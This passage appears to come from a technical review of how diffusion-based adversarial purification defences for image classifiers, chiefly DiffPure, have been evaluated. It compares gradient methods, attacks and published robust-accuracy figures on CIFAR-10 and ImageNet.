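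SODEF shows the same problem with the adjoint method. It adds to a classifier a block that solves a differential equation, designed so that nearby points all flow to the same stable point. A small perturbation should then disappear as the solution settles. SODEF's developers used the adjoint method to compute gradients, but this contraction probably makes the method work especially badly, because it has to retrace the solution. When Lee and Kim used backpropagation instead, SODEF's robust accuracy fell slightly below that of the classifier without the extra block.

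### How wrong was the adjoint gradient?

For DiffPure, Lee and Kim could only compare the adjoint method with another approximation. They made a cleaner comparison on a purifier that adds noise at the start but denoises deterministically. Its reverse process takes ten steps of size 0.01, which is short enough for exact backpropagation. Every comparison used PGD+EOT as the attack.

| Gradient | Step size in the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
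|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 0.010 | 70.47 |
| Full | 0.010 | 35.96 |
| Surrogate | 0.025 | 36.41 |

Only the gradient changed between the first two rows, and robust accuracy fell by 34.5 points. This is the paper's strongest evidence that adjoint gradients can cause attacks to miss adversarial examples. A surrogate with only four steps did almost as well as the exact gradient. Against the stochastic DiffPure, a four-step surrogate was much less effective and left robust accuracy at 62.93%. This may be because DiffPure adds random noise during denoising, which a four-step process replaces with fewer, larger additions, or because DiffPure takes 100 steps instead of ten, so four steps approximate it less closely.

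The size of the adjoint's error probably depends on how the solver is set up. Nie and colleagues had also tested a deterministic reverse process with adjoint gradients, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.86%, not far above Lee and Kim's 35.96% with the exact gradient. So the adjoint seems to have worked reasonably well in that experiment but badly in Lee and Kim's, possibly because of the long step of 0.01.

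Long steps can't explain the result for the stochastic DiffPure, however. Its steps are only 0.001 long, and the two gradients almost agreed at that length in the one-dimensional example, yet replacing the adjoint lowered robust accuracy by 27.5 points. An error in retracing the random path, or a mistake in the code, is a more likely cause. Lee and Kim did not look for the cause, but Kassis and colleagues later investigated it.

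These results also suggest that much of DiffPure's apparent robustness advantage over its deterministic variant came from a weaker attack on the stochastic version. The gap was 31 points in the tests by Nie and colleagues, but about 11 with the better gradients (46.84% against 35.96%). The comparison is rough because the two purifiers also differ in the number of steps.

### PGD+EOT against AutoAttack

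Lee and Kim changed the attack as well as the gradient. When they attacked DiffPure using the surrogate gradient, the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences left 63.60% robust accuracy, and PGD+EOT left 46.84%. This was surprising, because AutoAttack was meant to improve on plain PGD. The gap grew when they increased the amount of noise the purifier adds.

The four available combinations, including the original result of Nie and colleagues, are as follows.

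| Gradient | AutoAttack (%) | PGD+EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64 | 74.38 |
| Surrogate | 63.60 | 46.84 |

The total fall of 23.8 points can't be divided uniquely between the gradient and the attack, because the effect of each change depends on which is made first. Keeping AutoAttack and improving only the gradient lowers robust accuracy by 7 points, and switching to PGD+EOT then lowers it by another 17. In the other order, switching the attack while keeping the adjoint gradient raises accuracy by about 4 points, and improving the gradient then lowers it by 28. PGD+EOT was stronger than AutoAttack only with the better gradient, because a long attack with a bad gradient mostly takes more steps in bad directions.

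*ADBM* (2024), a paper about a newer purifier, confirms that the choice of attack matters even when the gradient is exact. With 20 purifications per gradient for both attacks, a version of DiffPure with only five denoising steps kept 42.2% accuracy under PGD+EOT and 62.70% under AutoAttack. The gap was smaller for other kinds of perturbation, at about ten points under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the sum of all the changes, and three under an ℓ2 limit. The paper suggests that randomness disturbs AutoAttack's automatic step size. The loss goes up and down by chance, so the attack may shorten its steps too early.

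*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* gives a different explanation and supports it with an experiment. AutoAttack's code accepts an image as adversarial if it fools the defence in a single random run. This makes sense for a deterministic classifier, which would make the same mistake every time. But an image that fools a purifier on only 3% of its random draws has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. If it does, AutoAttack accepts it, even though the purifier will almost certainly classify it correctly in the final test.

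The remedy was to purify each candidate 20 times and keep the one classified correctly least often. This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.11% to 56.25%, about the same as under a PGD attack with 20 steps and ten purifications per gradient (55.96%). On a purifier with a deterministic reverse process, accuracy fell from 50.20% to 40.62%, four points below its accuracy under the same PGD attack. The flaw may also explain why Nie and colleagues sometimes measured lower robust accuracy with the version of AutoAttack meant for deterministic defences.

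The flawed selection is therefore the better-supported cause, but it may not be the only one. Correcting it removed six to ten points, while the gaps in Lee and Kim's tests and the *ADBM* tests were 17 and 20 points. Those tests used a PGD attack with ten times as many steps, which probably explains part of the remaining difference. The 63.60% figure understates how much the surrogate gradient improved the attack, and the gradient probably accounts for more than 7 of the 23.8 points.

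### Recommendations and gradual noise scheduling

Lee and Kim recommended that evaluators backpropagate through the full defence where memory allows and through a surrogate where it does not. They also recommended PGD+EOT instead of AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. Evaluators should also try several surrogates and report the lowest accuracy, because it is not always obvious which surrogate gives the strongest attack.

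Their ImageNet tests illustrate the last point. The tests used a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a purifier that adds noise for 200 of the 1,000 steps. Memory limited the surrogate to ten network calls, and PGD ran for only 20 steps. The table shows robust accuracy when the defence and the surrogate purify the image once or twice.

| Rounds in the defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, one round in the surrogate (%) | Robust accuracy, two rounds in the surrogate (%) |
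|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.80 | 19.84 | 26.84 |
| 2 | 59.06 | 27.85 | 25.00 |

If Lee and Kim had used only the one-round surrogate, they would have measured a gain of eight points of robustness from a second round of purification. When they attack the two-round defence with a two-round surrogate, the gain is about five points, and the second round lowers clean accuracy by nearly six points. Even the best of these scores is far below the 40.93% to 44.39% that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure on ImageNet, although the amounts of noise and the attacks differ.

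Lee and Kim also proposed a defence, gradual noise scheduling, which purifies the image over several rounds and increases the noise in later rounds, using three noise levels in all. They tested it with six surrogates on CIFAR-10. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the noising steps and then the denoising steps of one round.

| Surrogate | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| (30, 5), (50, 5), (125, 5), (125, 5) | 56.80 |
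| (30, 1), (50, 1), (125, 10) | 56.13 |
| (30, 1), (50, 1), (125, 5) | 55.82 |
| (125, 5), (125, 5) | 62.73 |
| (125, 10) | 60.16 |
| (125, 5) | 61.60 |

Lee and Kim reported the lowest score, 55.82%, which is nine points above DiffPure's 46.84%. The surrogates that left out the low-noise rounds were four to seven points weaker than the best one, so an evaluator who had tried only those would have put the defence's score at about 60%. The best surrogate calls the network only seven times per purification. Lee and Kim used it to evaluate their defence on every other dataset, but did not show that it was also the strongest there.

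Gradual noise scheduling's nine-point lead over DiffPure is less certain than it looks, because the two scores come from surrogates of different quality. DiffPure's surrogate is a coarser version of a single denoising run. The surrogate for gradual noise scheduling approximates a sequence of rounds and uses only one denoising step in each of the first two. If it is the less accurate surrogate, part of the lead comes from a weaker attack.

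This limit applies to the surrogate method in general. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), a paper on choosing the noise level separately for each image, still describes surrogate gradients as an efficient approximation, and *ADBM* considers the surrogate attack insufficient partly because it lacks the full gradient. A better gradient or a longer attack could lower any of Lee and Kim's surrogate scores further. Their own data already showed a sign of this for DiffPure, where robust accuracy fell from 62.93% to 50.12% to 46.84% as they shortened the surrogate's steps. Even the shortest steps they reported were five times as long as the defence's own.

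## Full gradients within limited memory, 2023–2024

Lee and Kim had differentiated a 20-step copy of DiffPure because a graphics card could not hold the intermediate results of all 100 steps. Gradient checkpointing, a technique from the training of deep networks, gives the full gradient with less memory by recomputing intermediate results during backpropagation instead of storing them all. Three research groups used it to attack DiffPure in 2023 and 2024, and their attacks left it with between 44.5% and 46.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

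### How checkpointing works

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every network call to multiply by the matrices J₁ to J_N. On large images, these results take up several gigabytes per denoising step. But each step passes only an image to the next, so an attacker who has saved a step's starting image can rerun that step to recover its intermediate results.

1. Add noise to the input up to t*, then run all N denoising steps, saving only the image at the start of each.
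2. Classify the purified image and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the image from the start of the last denoising step and run that step again, this time keeping its intermediate results.
4. Use these results to multiply g by J_Nᵀ, then delete them.
5. Treat the step before it in the same way, and continue back to the first denoising step.
6. Multiply by √α(t*) to account for the initial noising.

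In the one-dimensional example with five steps, the attacker starts from g = 1 and reruns the step that began at t = 0.02, which gives g = 0.910. Rerunning the step that began at t = 0.04 multiplies this by 0.857 to give 0.780, and the other three steps bring it to 0.643, 0.519 and finally 0.418. Ordinary backpropagation gives the same final value, but here the attacker never holds more than one step's results in memory.

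Unlike the adjoint method, checkpointing reads the earlier images from memory, so it has no path to retrace.

The random noise that DiffPure adds at each step does not appear in that step's derivative. But an attacker who saves only every fifth image has to rerun five steps at a time, and the rerun must use the same random numbers as the first run. Otherwise the gradient is for a different purification from the one the classifier saw. Checkpointing gives exact gradients when implemented correctly, but Kassis and colleagues later found flaws in the code of published attacks that used it.

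### Memory and time

Checkpointing saves the most memory on large images. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that differentiating through five denoising steps of a model for 256×256 images takes up to 25 GB, or about 5 GB per step. DiffPure takes 150 steps on ImageNet, so ordinary backpropagation would need roughly 750 GB. Checkpointing needs about 5 GB for the current step, plus about 120 MB for the 150 saved images, each of which has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 four-byte values (0.79 MB).

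A full-gradient attack needs memory in proportion to the number of steps only if it uses ordinary backpropagation, though Yang and colleagues still described this as a requirement of full-gradient attacks in 2025.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) measured the memory and time needed to compute one gradient on CIFAR-10, using a batch of 16 images and a graphics card with 49 GB of memory. They call their version of checkpointing "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding".

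| Denoising steps | Ordinary backpropagation, memory (GB) | Ordinary backpropagation, time (s) | Checkpointing, memory (GB) | Checkpointing, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | 0.45 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 0.83 | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 38.8 | 1.80 | 2.8 | 1.82 |
| 30 | Did not fit | – | 2.9 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | Did not fit | – | 3.9 | 85.81 |

Between 5 and 20 steps, ordinary backpropagation used about 1.6 GB more memory for each additional step, while checkpointing used about 1.2 MB more.

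The equal running times are surprising, because checkpointing runs the purifier forwards twice. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the second forward run should add about a third to the total. Kang and colleagues may have left the first forward run out of their timing. In either case, the number of steps determines how much computation the attack needs. For the full 100-step DiffPure, an attack like Lee and Kim's would need 400,000 forward network calls per image, and checkpointing doubles that.

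The table compares checkpointing with the three earlier ways of computing a gradient through a purifier with N denoising steps. The memory column uses the 256×256 example with N = 150 and excludes the model's weights and the classifier. The surrogate has M = 10 steps, the number that Lee and Kim had the resources to run on ImageNet.

| Method | What it computes | Memory | Network passes per gradient | Source of error |
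|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | The classifier's gradient at the purified image, applied to the input | Almost none | N forward | Ignores how the purifier changes a perturbation |
| Adjoint | The gradient of the continuous reverse process, solved in finite steps | 5 GB | 2N forward, N backward | Finite steps and a badly retraced path |
| Surrogate | The exact gradient of a purifier with M steps | 50 GB | M forward, M backward | The shorter purifier differs from the real one |
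| Checkpointing | The exact gradient of the purification that ran | 5 GB, plus 0.12 GB of images | 2N forward, N backward | Rounding and coding mistakes |

With any of the four methods, the attacker still has to average over several random purifications. The adjoint method and checkpointing need about the same number of network passes, so the adjoint method saves only the 120 MB of stored images. Nie and colleagues could have obtained the full gradient with about the same amount of computation.

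### DiffPure under the full gradient

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked DiffPure as a baseline for their own defence. They considered the adjoint method insufficient and used checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and ten purifications per gradient. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure with the large classifier WideResNet-70-16 had 44.53% robust accuracy, compared with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported for that classifier.

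*ADBM*, which proposes a defence and tests it with the same kind of attack, argues that all earlier evaluations of DiffPure were too weak. Its objection is that the surrogate attack does not compute the full gradient, and that the attack by Chen and colleagues used too few PGD steps or purifications. Its own attack used the full gradient, 200 steps and 20 purifications per gradient, and was run three times on 512 images. DiffPure kept a robust accuracy of 45.83%. With 40 purifications per gradient it kept 45.64%, and with 400 steps 46.16%. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs, which was above one percentage point, so a longer attack of this type would probably not lower the accuracy much further.

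The table lists results for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16 at t* = 0.1. The surrogate figure is the one *ADBM* quotes from Lee and Kim. It is probably for this larger classifier, since Lee and Kim's 46.84% was for the smaller WideResNet-28-10.

| Attack | Gradient | Purifications per gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | Surrogate | 20 | 51.13 |
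| Chen and colleagues, PGD | Full | 10 | 44.53 |
| Kang and colleagues, modified AutoAttack | Full | 20 | 45.31 |
| *ADBM*, PGD | Full | 20 | 45.83 |

The three full-gradient results are within 1.3 points of each other, although the attacks used different step sizes, numbers of purifications and, in one case, a different loss. This is good evidence that a single-draw accuracy of about 45% was close to the limit of what this kind of attack could reach. It also weakens the *ADBM* team's criticism of Chen and colleagues, whose attack left a slightly lower accuracy with half as many purifications. The criticism refers to 53.52%, a figure that appears only in an appendix of the paper by Chen and colleagues. According to the appendix, this test followed the paper's general setup, which uses AutoAttack, so the higher number may reflect AutoAttack's weakness against randomised defences.

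The exact gradient improved on the surrogate by much less than the surrogate had improved on the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's attack and the *ADBM* attack both used 200 PGD steps and 20 purifications, and their results differ by 5.3 points, while two separate samples of 512 images can differ by about six points by chance. With WideResNet-28-10 there is almost no gap, as Lee and Kim measured 46.84% and Kang and colleagues 46.88%. The surrogate attack had therefore found most of the adversarial examples that a full-gradient attack finds, with a fifth of the forward network calls, or a tenth if checkpointing reruns are counted.

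The full gradient also lowered DiffPure's accuracy under other attacks. Chen and colleagues measured 12.89% against StAdv, which shifts pixels out of place. Nie and colleagues had reported 55.0%, but with a different classifier. The fall was smaller against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe a drop from 80.60% to 75.59%, but the first number comes from a purifier with noise level t* = 0.075 and the second from one with t* = 0.125. Kang and colleagues attacked the purifier with t* = 0.075 and measured 70.31%.

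### Is the purifier or the classifier at fault?

Chen and colleagues observed that an adversarial example could not make the diffusion model produce an image of a different class. The purified image still showed the right object but kept part of the perturbation, and the classifier then misclassified it. They concluded that most of DiffPure's weakness came from the classifier.

To support this, they replaced the ordinary classifier with one built from a diffusion model. This classifier adds noise to the image and uses the diffusion model to predict that noise once for each class, assuming the image belongs to that class. It then picks the class with the smallest prediction error. With DiffPure in front of the classifier, robust accuracy rose from 53.52% to 69.92%. But the new classifier calls the diffusion network many more times, which makes the whole system harder to attack, so some of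 the gain may come from a weaker attack.

Their full defence replaces DiffPure with five optimisation steps that make the image more probable under the diffusion model, and it scored 75.67%. They measured this with BPDA because the exact gradient requires second derivatives and took too much memory. They compared the two attacks only on a one-step version, which scored 69.92% under BPDA and 69.53% under the exact gradient. This agreement is weak evidence about the five-step version, since BPDA's identity approximation is more accurate for a short procedure than a long one.

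In each optimisation step, their defence picks one noise level at random. Averaging over all the noise levels instead gives the same direction on average, with less randomness. When they did this, the accuracy of the purification stage with an ordinary classifier fell from 71.68% to 2.34% under BPDA. They argue that the random choice smooths out the regions where adversarial examples are found, and that they had accounted for randomness by averaging 100 purifications. Still, a purifier that depends this heavily on randomness needs a stronger test than BPDA.

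Chen and colleagues also measured how much DiffPure's gradients vary. For each of 100 images, they computed the gradient ten times and took the cosine similarity between each pair, then averaged the results. By this measure DiffPure was more than 640 times as random as their diffusion classifier, and they suggested that a thorough attack would average 640 purifications per gradient. They used ten to save time. The *ADBM* results indicate that ten was enough, probably because PGD takes many small steps and errors in one step partly cancel those in another. A 200-step attack with ten purifications per gradient still requires 2,000 purifications.

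### DiffAttack and its extra loss

Kang and colleagues expected the exact gradient alone to be insufficient for attacking DiffPure. They argued that the gradient could vanish or explode because DiffPure applies a deep network at every denoising step, so the attacker has to backpropagate through thousands of layers.

A loss computed at some intermediate step has a shorter way back to the input. One could classify the half-denoised images, but a classifier trained on clean images gives poor gradients on noisy ones, and training one for each noise level would cost too much. Kang and colleagues instead compared the images on the way up with those on the way down:

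L = L_cls + λ · average over t of d(x_t, x′_t)

Here L_cls is the usual classification loss, x_t is the image after noising to time t, x′_t is the denoised image when the reverse process gets back to t, and d is a distance between x_t and x′_t. Maximising the second term pushes the denoised image away from its noised counterpart, which spoils the reconstruction. Spreading the chosen times evenly over the whole process worked better than placing them all near one end.

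They also proved an inequality to justify this loss. Let q_t and q′_t be the distributions of x_t and x′_t for an attacked image. The total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies

D(q_t, q′_t) ≤ ½√(E‖s − ∇log q′_t‖² + C₁) + √(2 − 2·exp(−C₂‖δ‖²)) + ε

where s is the diffusion network's output, δ is the perturbation, C₁ is a constant, C₂ = 1/(8(1 − α(t))), and ε is the purifier's reconstruction error on clean images. They interpret it as follows. If the attacker makes the left-hand side large, the network's error on the right must be large too.

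This interpretation fails for the perturbations in their experiments. A full-size CIFAR-10 perturbation has ‖δ‖² = 12.1, and at t = 0.1 the variance 1 − α is 0.104, so C₂‖δ‖² is about 14.5 and the middle term is about 1.41. At earlier times 1 − α is smaller, and the term stays at that value. The left-hand side never exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any network and gives no information about its error. The loss may still work, but the theorem doesn't provide evidence that it does.

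In their experiments, Kang and colleagues built their attack on AutoAttack, with 100 steps and 20 purifications per gradient, and compared its results with the adjoint results of Nie and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classifier | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy, adjoint (%) | Robust accuracy, DiffAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64 | 46.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 82.81 | 71.88 |
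| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 71.29 | 45.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 4/255 | 81.25 | 75.00 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93 | 28.13 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39 | 31.25 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 4/255 | 43.18 | 32.81 |

On ImageNet, these results put DiffPure three to ten points behind the best adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison by Nie and colleagues, reversing its earlier lead over adversarial training.

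DiffAttack was much stronger than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but it differed in several ways at once. Besides using the exact gradient and an extra loss, Kang and colleagues kept optimising images that the defence had already misclassified. They reasoned that a random purifier that fails once may not fail often, and that more steps would push the image further from the decision boundary. This addresses much the same problem as in AutoAttack, which accepts an image after one misclassification that may be due to chance.

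The best evidence for the extra loss is a test of its weight λ. DiffPure kept 54.69% accuracy with λ = 0.1, 46.88% with λ = 1, and 53.12% with λ = 10. The loss therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about eight points in this attack. But the test did not include λ = 0, and Chen and colleagues and the *ADBM* team reached the same accuracy with plain PGD and no extra loss. The extra loss probably made up for a weakness of AutoAttack, not of the exact gradient.

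### Do gradients vanish in a long purifier?

The total shrinkage of the gradient depends on how much noise the purifier removes and hardly at all on the number of steps, so counting layers is misleading. Each denoising step changes the image only slightly, which keeps its matrix of derivatives close to the identity. In the one-dimensional example, each of DiffPure's 100 steps multiplies the gradient by a factor between 0.990 and 0.999, and the product is 0.486. With 1,000 steps, each factor would be closer to 1 and the product would still be about 0.49.

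Some directions shrink more than others. For a direction in which natural images hardly vary, with σ₀² = 0.001, the formula gives a factor of 0.009. A purifier should shrink such a direction, since it probably contains perturbation rather than content. The shrinkage does not stop PGD, which ignores the gradient's overall size, and a computer can easily represent a number a hundred times smaller.

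*ADBM* tests the same question on images by varying the number of denoising steps while keeping the amount of noise fixed, using the full-gradient attack each time. It compares purifiers that use DiffPure's random denoising with purifiers that use DDIM, a deterministic method that can cover a long stretch of the reverse process in one step.

| Denoising steps | Clean accuracy, random denoising (%) | Clean accuracy, DDIM (%) | Robust accuracy, random denoising (%) | Robust accuracy, DDIM (%) |
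|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.49 | 93.50 | 45.83 | 41.21 |
| 10 | 84.77 | 92.18 | 41.02 | 41.02 |
| 5 | 68.75 | 92.38 | 31.25 | 42.16 |
| 1 | 17.58 | 91.80 | – | 41.41 |

With DDIM, robust accuracy was the same with one step as with 100. Ordinary backpropagation easily handles a one-step purifier, which has no long chain in which a gradient could vanish. If differentiating through 100 steps had weakened the attack, the 100-step purifier would have looked more robust. Attacking a purifier with a long reverse process therefore requires more computation, but the added length does not make the purifier more robust. With random denoising, robust accuracy fell as the steps got longer, but clean accuracy fell too, because long random steps damage the image.

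Kang and colleagues also attacked a version of DiffPure that uses DDPM, the original discrete-step formulation of diffusion models, to which the adjoint method does not apply. With WideResNet-70-16 and 100 steps, BPDA left 74.22% robust accuracy and DiffAttack left 59.38%. The *ADBM* team used a DDPM purifier too and regard it as nearly the same as DiffPure's original one, yet plain PGD with the full gradient left only 45.83%. DiffAttack therefore also seems to have overestimated robustness on this purifier, by about 14 points, even though its loss was designed for long chains.

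### A purifier trained on attacked images

The defence in *ADBM* fine-tunes the diffusion model itself. DiffPure's model learned to remove noise from clean images, but under attack it receives images that also contain a perturbation. *ADBM* trains the model on a path from a noised attacked image to the clean one. Training subtracts a growing share of the perturbation as t falls, from none at t* to all of it at 0, so the model learns to remove the noise and the perturbation together. *ADBM* makes the perturbations with three PGD steps against the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

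They compared the two defences with five DDIM steps and the full-gradient attack, using 200 PGD steps and 20 purifications per gradient.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞, 8/255 (%) | ℓ1, 12 (%) | ℓ2, 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| *ADBM* | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The gain of 5.5 points against ℓ∞ attacks is larger than the spread of about two points between runs, and it is plausible because the same attack was used for both results being compared. Adding more noise in DiffPure gives a similar gain but loses more clean accuracy. When the *ADBM* team raised the noising steps from 100 to 150, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite effect on robust accuracy with the longer, random reverse process. Raising t* from 0.1 to 0.125 lowered it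 from 44.53% to 40.62%, though with 512 images the difference could be chance.

Neither purifier came close to adversarial training against the type of attack used in that training. The best adversarially trained classifier in the *ADBM* comparison, which was also trained on images generated by a diffusion model, kept 70.72% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. It kept only 8.48% against ℓ1 attacks and 28.98% against ℓ2 attacks, far below both purifiers.

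## Does randomness itself protect? 2022–2025

Full-gradient attacks left DiffPure with about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and defenders have a good argument that much of this robustness is real. The attacker has to choose an image before the purifier draws its noise, and for some inputs there may be no image that fools the defence on most draws, however accurate the gradient.

The claim that randomness protects can mean three things. Randomness may only hide the gradient from a weak attack, so a longer attack will undo the protection. It may limit even the best possible attack, because no single image fools the defence on most random draws. Or it may come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

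To see how randomness could limit the best attack, let W(x′, ξ) be 1 if the defence mislabels the image x′ under the random numbers ξ, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

max over x′ of E_ξ[W(x′, ξ)] ≤ E_ξ[max over x′ of W(x′, ξ)]

The left-hand side is the success rate of the best attacker who chooses x′ without knowing the noise, and the right-hand side is the success rate of one who learns the noise first. Suppose there are two equally likely noise draws, and one perturbed image fools the defence only under draw A while another does so only under draw B. An attacker who doesn't know the draw succeeds half the time, and one who knows it always succeeds. The gap between the two sides is the protection that comes from keeping the noise secret.

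### Can more steps replace averaging?

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker needs EOT. They attacked five defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging many gradients per step, this time using one gradient per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Original attack, steps × gradients per step | Success (%) | Attack without averaging, steps | Success (%) |
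|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Random pruning of neurons | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

The discontinuous activation is not random, but the original attack on it averaged over random perturbations to get a usable gradient. In each case, the attack without averaging computed no more gradients than the original, and usually far fewer. Gao and colleagues concluded that most stochastic defences are not random enough to stop ordinary PGD, because an attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness.

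Suppose that a single random gradient gives the right sign for some pixel value 55% of the time, whatever the pixel's current value. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the pixel value moves among nine positions, and in the long run it is on average only 32% of the way from its original value to the limit in the right direction. With steps of 0.2/255, there are 81 positions and the average is 89%. Reaching that average takes about 400 steps, but the small steps average out the randomness in the gradients, so the attacker doesn't have to average them explicitly.

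Experiments on purifiers largely fit this argument. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Yiming Liu, Kezhao Liu and colleagues attacked four purifiers with 20 steps of size 2/255, which leaves little room for averaging across steps. Averaging each gradient over ten purifications instead of one lowered robust accuracy by 12 to 13 points for every purifier, and DiffPure's fell from 69.04% to 55.96%. With 200 steps and 20 purifications per gradient, DiffPure's fell to 48.93%, so the short attack without averaging had overstated its robustness by about 20 points.

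The full-gradient attacks on DiffPure showed that more averaging hardly matters once the attack has 200 steps, so a failure to average probably doesn't explain the remaining 45%. An attack with several thousand very small steps and one purification per step would test this more directly, but neither Chen and colleagues nor *ADBM* reports one. Gao and colleagues themselves found EOT useful against defences with enough randomness, which probably include purifiers.

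### Giving the attacker the noise

Yiming Liu and colleagues measured how much the purifier's robustness depends on keeping its noise secret. Their "deterministic white-box" test gives the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier will use on the image. The attacker is then attacking an ordinary deterministic classifier and does not need EOT.

They tested two purifiers built like DiffPure, with t* = 0.1 and a smaller diffusion network. The DDPM purifier adds noise at the start and at every denoising step, while the DDIM purifier adds noise only at the start. They used the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the full gradient, computed with checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues later re-tested this evaluation. The table shows robust accuracy against attackers with different levels of knowledge. When all the noise is secret, each gradient uses ten purifications.

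| Noise known to the attacker | DDPM purifier (%) | DDIM purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27 | 42.19 |
| Initial noise only | 45.41 | 4.98 |
| Denoising noise only | 35.25 | – |
| All | 16.80 | 4.98 |

The classifier without a purifier scored 0%. When the attacker knew which noise to expect, the DDPM purifier lost 30 of its 47 points and the DDIM purifier lost nearly everything. These losses are evidence against the usual explanation of DiffPure, which suggests that purification works mainly by masking the perturbation with noise. If it did, knowing the noise should make little difference, since the noise is still there. Noise that the attacker knows is only a constant added to the image, and it does not remove the perturbation.

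The noise added during denoising seems to matter more than the initial noise. An attacker who knew only the initial noise lowered the DDPM purifier's accuracy by about two points, and one who knew only the denoising noise lowered it by twelve. Hiding either kind from the attacker was enough to preserve most of the robustness. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that DiffPure was much less robust with a deterministic reverse process, although part of that loss may have come from the attack having a better gradient.

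The robustness of DiffPure itself, which uses a larger network, fell from 55.96% to 22.76% when the attacker knew all the noise. That of a purifier based on EDM, another formulation of diffusion models, fell from 62.50% to 13.33%. The EDM purifier had looked the most robust of the four in the ordinary test, but it lost the most when the attacker knew the noise.

Yiming Liu and colleagues describe the test as realistic if the attacker knows the seed of the purifier's random number generator. A defender can easily prevent this by using unpredictable random numbers, so the test is more useful as a diagnostic than as a model of a real attack. It separates robustness due to removing perturbations from robustness due to the attacker not knowing the random numbers.

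The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Attacking a fixed function is easier than attacking an average over random ones, so a short attack will come closer to its best result when the noise is known. When the attack on the secret-noise version was increased to 200 steps and 20 purifications, the DDPM purifier's accuracy fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. Its gap shrank from 30 points to 24, and DiffPure's from 33 to 26. Both gaps are still far larger than the difference between any two good attacks on DiffPure in the earlier tests.

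### Attack paths and the loss landscape

To explain the gap, Yiming Liu and colleagues compared the paths of two 20-step attacks on the first 128 test images, one with EOT and one with known noise. They then plotted the loss over the plane that contains both final perturbations. The loss rose steeply in the direction found with known noise and only gently in the direction found with EOT. They contrasted this with adversarially trained classifiers, whose loss stays fairly flat in every direction.

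Averaging over more purifications brought the EOT direction closer to the known-noise direction and lowered robust accuracy, but both effects levelled off. Yiming Liu and colleagues concluded that purifiers mainly "evade the most effective attack directions" and are poor at removing perturbations.

The known-noise direction is best only for one draw, although this wording suggests that a best direction exists and that EOT fails to find it. An attacker who doesn't know the draw needs a direction that works on as many draws as possible, which may be quite different.

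They also tested whether a single direction works across many draws. They restricted the DDPM purifier to 128 fixed sets of random numbers, gave all of them to the attacker, and computed one perturbation of size 1/255 from the average of the 128 gradients. They scaled this perturbation by up to 16 times and measured the loss, which rose much less than it did for a perturbation made for one known draw. They took this as evidence that no single direction harms the purifier under every draw.

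The experiment covers only directions that one gradient step can find. An attack with many steps could reach a harmful image by a curved path that the initial gradient doesn't reveal. The losses were also small, on the order of 0.1, at which the classifier still gives the right class about 90% of the probability. The result therefore describes the loss near a clean image and cannot rule out shared adversarial examples further away. Robust accuracy under strong EOT attacks is better evidence about those. These attacks found one for roughly half the images.

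### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at the purified images. They ran a DDPM purifier at DiffPure's noise level on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured distances between each image and its clean original, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

A PGD attack moved images a Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the originals. The distance was 8.98 after noising and 3.65 after denoising, more than three times the distance before purification. The largest change to a single pixel value grew tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.317. Perceived similarity, scored so that identical images get 1, fell from about 0.965 to between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the kind of denoising. Purification therefore does not bring an attacked image back towards the original, at least at this size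 of perturbation.

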